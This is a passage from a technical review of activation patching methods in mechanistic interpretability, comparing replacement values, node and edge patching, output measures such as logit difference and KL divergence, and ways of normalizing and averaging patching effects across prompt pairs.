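Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the current prompt, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A zero, a mean, an activation from a random prompt and a fitted constant contain no information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same amount. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does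 the least damage.

They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this reasoning, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect came from using zero as the replacement value. Substituting activations from corrupted prompts with different names did only slightly more damage than substituting the optimal constant, which did 88.9% as much damage at the median.

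Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on the damage from removing prompt-specific information, which is not quite the same as the component's contribution in a normal run. The fitted constant may help other components compensate. It can also supply anything that all the prompts share, so a component with a fixed but essential output can look unimportant.

Replacement values also differ in how strongly they intervene on each pair. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, an inserted value v corresponds to

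λ = (v − midpoint) / (half the clean value minus half the corrupted value).

Copying the activation from the matched corrupted prompt always gives λ = −1, but with a fixed replacement value, λ depends on the pair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the corrupted value. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, the midpoint is the same, but setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −10. Inserting a dataset mean of 2.5 gives λ = +0.5 for the first pair and +2.5 for the second, where it strengthens the signal that the patch was supposed to remove. An average over pairs therefore combines interventions of very different strengths, and the most extreme ones occur on the pairs whose activations differ least.

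### Whole components or single connections

A component may help through one connection and hurt through another. For example, a head might raise the logit difference by 1.0 through a later head and lower it by 0.8 through an MLP. If these effects add, patching the whole head (node patching) shows a net contribution of 0.2, while patching each connection separately (edge patching) shows both effects. Edge patching is more precise, but there are many more connections than components to test.

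Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect a finished circuit's score. They list six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which token positions to change, which direction to patch in, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

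Miller and colleagues then retested the unchanged IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained the original score of 87% by ablating the nodes outside the circuit at specific token positions, using mean activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues took their means from 100 such prompts and changed the other ablation choices. They separately varied the number of prompts used for the mean.

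| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Insert resampled activations instead of means | Lower, but not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions specified by the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher, rising steadily with the number of prompts |

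The score is higher for edges even though this test removes more of the model. Ablating the nodes outside the circuit leaves every connection between the circuit's own nodes intact, while ablating edges also removes any of these connections that the circuit does not include. A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so some of the removed connections probably weakened that preference. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of edges, so the edge test fits their hypothesis better than the node test they used.

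The number of prompts probably affects the score because a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them. Such a mean acts partly like a resampled activation, and resampling also gave lower scores. Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template for their means. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness on prompts that name the subject first, so the mix of prompts affects this score too.

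The replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection is unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information in place, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automated methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when scored against the circuit defined by zero ablation. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling, which matched how they searched.

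### Patching several components together

The effects of patching components separately need not add up to the effect of patching them together. If the output depends on having both A and B, denoising either alone has no effect, but denoising both restores the output completely. If either is enough, denoising A, B or both restores the output completely, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

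Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large discrepancy of this kind in IOI. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit increase the logit difference when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit has been noised, they push the output towards the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

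Studies of factual recall often patch a sliding window of neighbouring layers, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. They corrupted the input to GPT-2 XL with noise, restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, and measured the probability of the right answer. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum of the single-layer effects. Across other measures and corruptions, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

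Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring neighbouring layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, and the layers may also do something together that none can do alone. Part of the excess could come from using probability, which does not rise in proportion to the logits. A peak from a ten-layer window shows that some combination of those layers can restore the answer, but not that the layer at the centre stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

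### Matching the method to the claim

The evidence a patch provides depends on what the researcher means to claim.

| Claim | Suitable experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring this component is enough to bring back the behaviour | Denoise the component | Which earlier components produced its activation |
| The model depends on this component when everything else works normally | Noise the component | Whether a component with no effect has a substitute |
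| This circuit is enough for the behaviour | Noise everything outside the circuit | Whether every part of the circuit is necessary |
| One component influences another directly | Patch the connection between them | How much the component matters through other routes |
| The model needs prompt-specific information from this component | Insert a mean or optimal constant | What the component provides on every prompt |
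| These layers together can restore the answer | Denoise the layers jointly | How much each layer contributes |

Direction matters for testing a whole circuit as well as for finding its parts. Denoising all the circuit's components in the corrupted run shows whether the behaviour returns, but the inserted activations come from a clean run of the full model, so they may contain information from outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that noising everything outside the circuit blocks this information if the test ablates edges. That makes noising the stricter test of whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

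When exploring an unfamiliar behaviour, it makes sense to patch every component in both directions using the same pairs. Both directions use the same clean and corrupted runs, so the second adds only one patched run per component and pair. Components that matter in either direction are candidates for the circuit. If noising a component has the larger effect, the researcher can look for its partners by denoising it together with others. If denoising has the larger effect, the researcher can noise the component and see which others become more important.

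The replacement value should depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If it is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, activations from matched prompts with other names are a good default. If it is also supposed to explain how the model predicts that a name comes next, the replacement must remove that information too. Zero ablation does this, but the zeros may also disrupt other computation in the model. Activations from corrupted prompts that call for a different kind of word are usually better where researchers can construct such prompts. The units being ablated should also match the claim. If the circuit is made of connections at particular token positions, the test needs to ablate all other connections and positions.

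## Choosing the output measure: probability, logit difference or KL divergence

Each patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. To measure how much a patch changed the output, researchers have to reduce these logits to one number. Most use the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions.

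Write z(t) for the logit of token t. Its probability is

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. With r for the right answer and w for the chosen wrong answer, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What changes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) | The right answer gains or loses against all other tokens together | Which of the other tokens gained or lost |
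| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | The right answer gains or loses against one wrong answer | All other tokens, and any shift that r and w share |
| KL divergence | Σ P_clean(t) ln(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | Any token's probability moves towards or away from its value in the clean run | Whether the change has anything to do with the task |

In denoising, a helpful patch raises the probability or logit difference but lowers the KL divergence, so a fall in KL divergence counts as a positive effect. The logit difference equals ln(P(r)/P(w)), because the softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels in the ratio.

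### The same shift at different starting points

Suppose only two answers are possible, so that P(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference then has these effects on probability:

| Logit difference before and after | Probability before and after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.6 |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 |
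| +4 to +6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 1.6 |

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit because each component adds its output to the residual stream. A head can add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the run.

Probability can also exaggerate the gap between strong and weak components. If the logit difference starts at −4, a patch that adds 2 raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and one that adds 4 raises it by 48. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logits but almost five times as large in probability.

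The curve also affects averages. A small shift in logits changes the probability by an amount proportional to P(1 − P), which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1%. An average effect on probability therefore mostly reflects the pairs where the patched model's probability is near 50%, and the other pairs contribute little even though they are included.

### Factual recall

Meng and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this claim depends on the output measure. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers at every token position, then added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

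| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, and by that measure the last subject token has a much larger total effect than the other subject tokens. With the same noise and the logit difference, its effect is smaller than that of the middle subject tokens. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J. The shape of the probability curve may explain part of the difference, since restoring the last token could move the output into the steep part of the curve while smaller effects elsewhere leave it in the flat part. These effects are summed over all layers, so they don't rule out a peak in the middle layers at the last token, but they weaken the claim that this position matters far more than the rest of the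 name.

### The floor under probability

A more serious problem with probability is that it limits the measured effect of components that work against the right answer. In denoising, the effect of a patch on probability is P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r). Since P_patched(r) cannot be negative, the effect cannot fall below −P_corrupted(r).

When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject in IOI prompts, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative effect was two standard deviations below the mean, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027, which meant that patching a head had to lower the remaining probability by at least nine tenths. Patching the negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, nearly three quarters, so the head went undetected. With the logit difference,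 both negative name movers stood out.

A more thorough corruption makes the floor problem worse. When three unrelated names replaced the original ones, the probability of the right name fell to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable using probability. Corrupting with noise left the probability at 0.13, and both were detectable. The floor is much less of a problem in noising, which starts from the clean run, where the right name has a probability of about 0.48 and has room to move in both directions.

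Zhang and Nanda also compared the measures on completing Python documentation and on sentences about the year a war ended. The table shows the heads they detected with token replacement.

| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second mention of the subject changed | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | The same, without 11.10 | The same as logit difference |
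| IOI, the other two names changed | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| End year | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; negative: 10.7 |
| Documentation | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

Probability gave the shortest list every time. KL divergence missed both negative name movers in the second row. The floor can't explain this, because KL divergence has no upper limit and a harmful patch can always increase it. So switching from probability to KL divergence doesn't guarantee that patching will find negative heads.

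### What the logit difference cancels

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference mainly because it cancels effects that the two answers share. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names helps the model predict that a name comes next, but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John". If "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 30% and the head adds 1 to both logits, the probability of "Mary" rises to 40%, while the logit difference stays the same. Whether this is an advantage depends on the claim. Researchers studying how the model knows that a name should come next would want to find this head, and the logit difference would miss it.

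The logit difference can also rise because a patch damages the model. Suppose that on the Colosseum prompt "Paris" has a logit of 9, "Rome" has 12, and the other 50,000 tokens have 0. A patch that halves every logit raises the logit difference from −3 to −1.5, which looks like progress towards "Paris", but the probability of "Paris" falls from 3.7% to 0.2%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive, which is a particular risk in denoising because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. They advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

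### Choosing the wrong answer

The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it depends on which wrong answer the researcher selects. For example, if the right answer to a four-option question is A, a head might lower the logit of B by 3 and change nothing else. The head's effect is 3 if the researcher compares A with B, 0 if they compare A with C, and 0.75 if they compare A with the mean logit of all four options. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses the mean of the options as its reference, and points out that some components support the right option by lowering the others.

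The logit difference usually compares the clean prompt's right answer with the corrupted prompt's right answer, as in *Beyond Patching* (2026). This suits a claim about how the model distinguishes the two prompts. It is less suitable if the model's main alternative to the right answer on the clean prompt is a third word.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) subtracts the logit of the strongest competing token from the logit of the right answer. This avoids picking a weak competitor, but the competitor can change between runs. If the right answer has a logit of 5 and its competitors have 4 and 3, the margin is 1. A patch that lowers the first competitor from 4 to 1 raises the margin only to 2, because the second competitor is now the strongest.

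Some tasks have many right and wrong answers. For a war that began in 1745, Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier ones. There are 54 two-digit endings above 45 and 45 below it, so a head that raises every year's logit by 0.1 scores 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9, even though it doesn't favour later years. Comparing the average logit of each set would remove this bias.

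When a model is usually wrong, the right answer may be a poor choice of output to measure. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) argues that measuring it targets the circuit that would produce the right answer instead of the one the model uses. The study records the model's own answers to pairs of prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =", and looks for the units that make the model prefer its first answer to its second. This lets researchers keep the prompts the model gets wrong. However, the method has nothing to measure when the model gives the same answer to both prompts, and a unit that scores highly may be contributing to errors.

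The logit difference can also be used to select which pairs to patch. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) measures whether a model starts a citation by comparing the logits of an opening bracket and a full stop. A head that lowered the full stop's logit would raise this score even if it made the model continue the sentence with a comma and no citation followed. The study also restricts patching to pairs in which the model clearly prefers the bracket in one case and the full stop in the other. Its results therefore describe clear-cut cases, and a less confident model might give other continuations more probability.

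When answers span several tokens, researchers must also choose which tokens to measure. *Beyond Patching* uses only the first token, as do Dura and colleagues. That fails for "South Korea" and "South Africa", whose logit difference is always zero because they share their first token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends KL divergence to longer answers, either by adding up the divergences at successive tokens of the expected answer or by comparing the probabilities of whole token sequences.

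### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence requires no choice of answer tokens, so researchers can apply it to any prediction. It is also never negative, so opposite errors cannot cancel in an average. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average logit difference matches the full model's, but its average KL divergence from the full model is still above zero.

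Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence for practical reasons. During one run of an early version of ACDC on IOI, the logit difference of the shrinking circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, with a target of 3.55. Whether the method kept a connection could therefore depend on whether the logit difference was above or below the target when it tested that connection. They call KL divergence the "least flawed" measure they tried, though it worked less well on the documentation task.

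The disadvantage is that KL divergence includes changes nobody is studying. A head that only shifts probability between "the" and "a" affects it as much as one that shifts the same probabilities between two names.

KL divergence also causes trouble for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the clean run's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. A method that uses only this gradient would give every connection a score of zero. Their method, EAP-IG, avoids the problem by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. On a task of naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit that matched GPT-2 small's full performance, which circuits based on actual patching did not. Hanna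 and colleagues suspect that the circuit did so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

Two papers from 2026 report numerical problems with KL divergence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found infinite values for Pythia-160M because some very small probabilities were rounded to zero, even with 64-bit numbers. The results with KL divergence were otherwise similar to those with the other measures. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits should prevent this failure.

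*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes instability when a model is almost certain of its answer. The study measured how far a Gemma 3 model's answers depended on the prompt directly rather than through its written reasoning. It did not patch heads, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the clean run gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and two patches reduce it to one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. The KL divergences are about 9.2 and 18.4, although both patched models would almost never give that answer. A few values this large can dominate an average.

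### Comparisons on newer models

Normalized logit difference was still the standard measure in late 2026, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Comparisons on newer models are more reassuring than Zhang and Nanda's, but narrower. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure based on the similarity of internal activations in Llama-3.1-8B. On one task, the two measures identified nearly the same heads and neurons, but the comparison didn't include logit difference.

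*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested a correction for gradient estimates of patching effects in Pythia-410M. The correction removed 72% of the error when the measure was a single logit, 70% for the logit difference, and about 62% for both probability and log probability. Probability and log probability behaved almost identically because the changes were small, and the logarithm is nearly linear over small changes. Disagreements between measures should therefore matter most for the patches with the largest effects, which are the ones researchers care about.

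Dura and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 32 maths word problems, which it attempted with and without written reasoning. They selected heads using two measures: the margin over the strongest alternative, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that is always finite. They then set the selected heads to zero while the model reasoned in writing. Accuracy fell from 66% to 0% for heads chosen by divergence and to 6% for those chosen by margin, compared with 38% for randomly chosen heads. The gap between the two measures is only two problems out of 32, so it is weak evidence about which is better. Zeroing heads selected for their response to random activations also reduced accuracy, to 13% and 28%, so both measures may partly pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

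### Reporting several measures

Every measure uses the same logits, so calculating several takes almost no extra compute once the patched run is finished. For a claim about how a model chooses between particular answers, the logit difference is the best main measure. Researchers should report it alongside the separate logits of both answers, the log probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence. Log probability can keep falling even when the probability is already close to zero, but it changes little once the right answer is almost certain. If several wrong answers are plausible, the logit difference for each is worth reporting too.

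When the measures disagree, the pattern often suggests the reason:

| Pattern | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the right answer's log probability doesn't | The patch suppresses the wrong answer or damages the model | The separate logits, and the tokens that gained probability |
| Logit difference changes, but probability hardly does | Probability is close to 0 or 1 | The right answer's probability before the patch |
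| Probability changes, but logit difference doesn't | The component affects both answers alike | The combined probability of the two answers |
| KL divergence changes, but logit difference doesn't | The component affects other tokens | The tokens that contribute most to the divergence |
| The effect depends on the wrong answer | The component acts on particular competitors | The logit of each competitor |

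Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice to matter less when researchers test a finished circuit, because all measures should then agree. But the manual IOI circuit scored well on average logit difference and still failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, so the measures may disagree. Agreement with the model's answers is a poor measure for single heads, because a head can contribute a lot without changing the top answer. For a complete circuit, though, it is close to what most readers want to know.

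## Normalizing effects and averaging them over pairs

A patching effect of 0.5 in logit difference is half the behaviour on a pair whose clean and corrupted runs differ by 1, but only a twentieth of it on a pair whose runs differ by 10. To put pairs, tasks and models on a common scale, researchers often divide the effect by the clean-corrupted gap. For denoising, this gives

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

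where each word stands for the output measure in that run. A component that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean output scores 1. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the head's patching effect was 2 and the gap was 7, so its normalized effect is 2/7, or about 0.29. For noising, the numerator is clean − patched.

Faithfulness is often the same ratio, with the circuit's output in place of the patched output, but studies use different baselines. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues subtract the output of a model with every component ablated from both the circuit's output and the full model's. They chose a ratio over a plain difference because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline to get the 87% they reported for IOI. They divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and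 the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 0.67 with the baseline and 0.75 without it.

### Scores outside 0 to 1

The ratio can be negative or exceed 1. Suppose the name movers contribute 5 to the gap on one IOI pair and the negative name movers contribute −1, for a total gap of 4. If these effects add, restoring only the name movers gives a normalized effect of 1.25, and restoring only the negative name movers gives −0.25. Likewise, in the earlier experiment on whole groups of heads, noising the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference 1.29 times as much as noising all 144 heads did.

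Scores below 0 or above 1 contain information, so researchers shouldn't clip them to that range. The CircuitKIT toolkit, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offers clipping as an option but keeps the sign by default. Seth and colleagues interpret a negative score as a real reversal, in which the isolated circuit does worse than the corrupted run.

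### The proportion mediated

In mediation analysis, the same ratio is called the proportion mediated, meaning the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In patching, the total effect is the clean-corrupted gap. In the simplest model, a treatment changes the mediator by a, each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by b, and the treatment also has a direct effect c′. Then

proportion mediated = ab / (ab + c′).

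If the indirect effect ab is 0.5 and the direct effect c′ is also 0.5, the indirect effect is 50% of the total effect. If c′ is −0.4, the total effect is only 0.1 and the proportion is 500%. If c′ is −0.6, the total effect is −0.1 and the proportion is −500%. The small change in c′ from −0.4 to −0.6 reverses the sign of the proportion, even though the indirect effect stays the same.

Statisticians have responded by restricting when to use the ratio. *manymome* (2023) describes a software package that calculates it only if all the effects have the same sign. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), a review of published studies, advises against using it in samples of fewer than 500 people, when direct and indirect effects oppose each other, and when the effects are too small to matter. Over a third of the studies in the review reported it, including 21 with fewer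 than 500 participants. The rule about signs would be hard to apply to patching because it would exclude IOI, where some heads make the right answer less likely.

The ratio of an indirect effect to a total effect can be unstable. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* (2026), a study of environmental exposures and liver health, estimated the proportion mediated for one liver enzyme at 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. The study obtained this estimate by calculating many plausible values of the ratio and summarizing them. Dividing the estimated indirect effect (−0.0033) by the estimated total effect (−0.0019) instead gives 174%.

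In medicine, much of this instability comes from sampling error in the total effect. In a patching study, researchers measure each pair's gap exactly, so a normalized effect of 20 on one pair is correct. But when they average these effects, a few pairs can dominate the result, however many pairs the study has, if gaps near zero are fairly common and the patching effect doesn't shrink with the gap. In the extreme case where the effect and the gap are independent normal variables with mean 0, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, so the average doesn't converge as more pairs are added.

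### Mean of ratios and ratio of means

Researchers can normalize each pair's effect and then take the mean, or they can divide the mean effect by the mean gap. The table shows the results of both methods for two components and three pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | | |
| Effect of A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
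| Effect of B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.07 | 0.14 |

B matters three times as much as A by the mean of ratios, but A matters more than three times as much as B by the ratio of means. The third pair causes the reversal, because B's modest effect of 0.3 is three times that pair's gap. Capping scores at 1 would still leave B ahead, with an average of 0.40 against 0.33 for A.

The ratio of means is also an average of the three normalized effects, but it weights each pair by its share of the total gap. The third pair gets a weight of 0.1/8.1, or 1.2%, instead of one third. In general, if R is the normalized effect and G the gap,

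mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(R, G) / mean of G.

The two averages therefore agree when the normalized effect is unrelated to the size of the gap. For B they differ by 0.93, because its normalized effect is much larger on the pair with the small gap.

The ratio of means divides every component's mean effect by the same number, the mean gap. If that gap is positive, the ratio of means ranks components in the same order as their mean raw effects, whereas the mean of ratios can rank them differently.

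Published scores depend on whether effects are averaged before or after they are normalized. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means for the IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, the circuit scored substantially higher.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher give two arguments for the ratio of means. The first is that most automated methods find circuits by averaging each connection's score over prompts, so they search for connections that explain the summed behaviour. This argument depends on the method, and Wu et al. acknowledge that a search could divide each pair's scores by its gap, which would fit the mean of ratios better. The second is that extreme scores on small-gap pairs mostly come from dividing by the small gap and should not dominate the result.

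Epidemiologists have also averaged effects before dividing them, for practical reasons. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* (2021) did so because the ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect was unstable across the many resampled versions of its data.

The ratio of means is the better default for patching too. It measures how much of the total gap a component accounts for, so it depends mostly on pairs where the model strongly distinguishes the two prompts. To describe a typical pair, one could report the median normalized effect, which is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

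### Dropping pairs with small gaps

Removing the third pair from the example would make the two averages agree, at 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. Many researchers would remove it without much thought, since there seems to be little behaviour to explain on a pair with a gap of 0.1. CircuitKIT applies a similar rule, reporting its normalized score as invalid if the gap is close to zero or negative.

However, removing the pair changes the target population. A's mean raw effect rises from 1.33 to 2.00 because A had no effect on the removed pair. By the earlier formula, the bias is 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 0.67. The result now describes pairs that the model separates clearly, and B might matter mainly on the others.

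A gap can be small because the model has low confidence on both prompts or because the corruption failed to remove the behaviour. It can also be small because large contributions cancel, in which case the pair still involves plenty of relevant computation. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* (2021) notes the same possibility in medicine, where an indirect effect can exist without a total effect because a direct effect offsets it.

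Negative gaps are a separate problem because they reverse the sign of the normalized effect. On a pair with a gap of −0.2, a patch that raises the logit difference by 0.1 has a normalized effect of −0.5, so a helpful component looks harmful. If each prompt's right answer is the other's wrong answer, keeping only pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly removes all negative gaps. Small positive gaps can remain, since logit differences of 0.05 and −0.05 count as two correct answers and leave a gap of only 0.1.

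Pairs with small gaps cause difficulty only when researchers divide a pair's effect by its gap, so these pairs can stay in the raw averages and in the ratio of means. If researchers need normalized effects for single pairs, they can set a minimum gap before patching and report raw effects for the pairs below it.

### Correlations created by a shared denominator

Dividing by the gap can also create correlations. Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even if all the quantities in them are independent. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* gives an example in which someone groups measurements of three bones at random and divides two of the measurements in each group by the third. The two ratios will probably have a correlation of about 0.5.

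For two heads with effects A and B and a gap G, all independent, Pearson's approximation is

correlation of A/G and B/G ≈ v_G² / √((v_A² + v_G²)(v_B² + v_G²)),

where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If all three vary equally in relative terms, this gives 0.5. If the relative variation is 10% for the effects and 20% for the gap, it gives 0.8. The formula assumes that both heads help. If one helps and the other hurts, the correlation is negative, which a researcher could easily mistake for compensation.

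In a real study, the heads' contributions help produce the gap, so the gap is not independent of the heads and the formula cannot be used to calculate the size of the false correlation. Correlating the raw effects avoids the shared denominator. Comparing only pairs with similar gaps is not a good alternative, because that would be selecting on a collider.

Dividing by the gap can also make a head's effect seem to depend on how difficult the prompts are when it doesn't. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference on every pair. Its normalized effect is 0.125 where the gap is 4 and 1 where the gap is 0.5. In a plot of normalized effect against the gap, the model would seem to rely on this head more when it is uncertain.

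### Extreme scores on single pairs

Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied how normalization affects scores for whole circuits. They defined unfaithfulness as |1 − faithfulness|, so 0 is best. In one task, subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small is given a phrase such as "The teachers from the schools" and should continue with a plural verb. The corrupted prompt makes the first noun singular. They measured the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and found a separate circuit of about 800 connections for each pair of prompts.

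Most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. That circuit was found on the same pair it was tested on, so a poor fit to an average over other prompts can't be the cause. Its score also changed erratically with circuit size. It was 0.267 with only 31 connections and about 80 at a larger size.

An unfaithfulness score of 20 can correspond to a small error. If the full model's gap is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, and the circuit's is 0.042, the two differ by only 4 percentage points, but that difference is 20 times the model's gap.

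To reduce the noise from circuit size, Wu, Tonin and Cevher assigned each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger one. Pairs with smaller gaps tended to have higher unfaithfulness. When they measured the difference between circuit and model without dividing it by the gap, pairs with larger gaps tended to have larger errors instead.

Dividing by a small number explains part of this. To explain why a circuit of a given size recovers a smaller share of a small gap, they propose what they call selective contribution scaling. When the gap is larger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the minor ones contribute about the same. A circuit that leaves out the minor connections therefore loses a larger share of a small gap.

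For example, suppose the main connections contribute 3.8 and the minor ones 0.2 on one pair, while on another they each contribute 0.1. If these contributions add, a circuit with only the main connections misses 5% of the first gap and 50% of the second. In absolute terms, it misses 0.2 on the first pair and 0.1 on the second, which reproduces both trends. This example doesn't explain values as high as 20, which would require the omitted connections to contribute 20 times the whole gap. That is possible if large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the full model.

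Wu, Tonin and Cevher checked the trends in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on subject-verb agreement, IOI and the task about the years of a war. The trends generally held, although many of the correlations were not statistically significant, often because nearly every circuit for a template was already faithful. On the task about years, the unnormalized error first rose with the gap and then fell, so they removed the pairs in the top 30% of each template's range of gaps before calculating the correlation. The positive trend on that task therefore applies only to small and medium gaps.

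They conclude that the variation between pairs is largely benign. This is a convincing reason not to read a score of 20 as a catastrophic failure, but it doesn't show that circuits work well on small-gap pairs, where the model is nearly undecided and a small error can change the answer. For these pairs, and for those the model gets wrong, checking whether the circuit gives the model's answer is better than interpreting the ratio.

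### Variation hidden by the average

Even an average of raw effects can hide large differences between pairs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, points out that an intervention that works on one set of prompts and does nothing on another still has a positive average effect. A researcher might then conclude that it works on all the prompts.

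In the note's IOI example, a sparse-autoencoder feature in the attention output seemed important when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the subject came first. The note's other example is a vector for steering a model's answers about gun rights. The average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly with the vector's strength, but a sizeable fraction of individual answers moved the other way.

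Miller and colleagues found similar variation in the faithfulness of the IOI circuit. Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. These are almost certainly due to tiny denominators, since even 10,000% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56 would be a logit difference of 356. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme ratios cannot explain. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The worst ratio will usually come from the prompt with the smallest denominator, so the largest error in logits is more informative.

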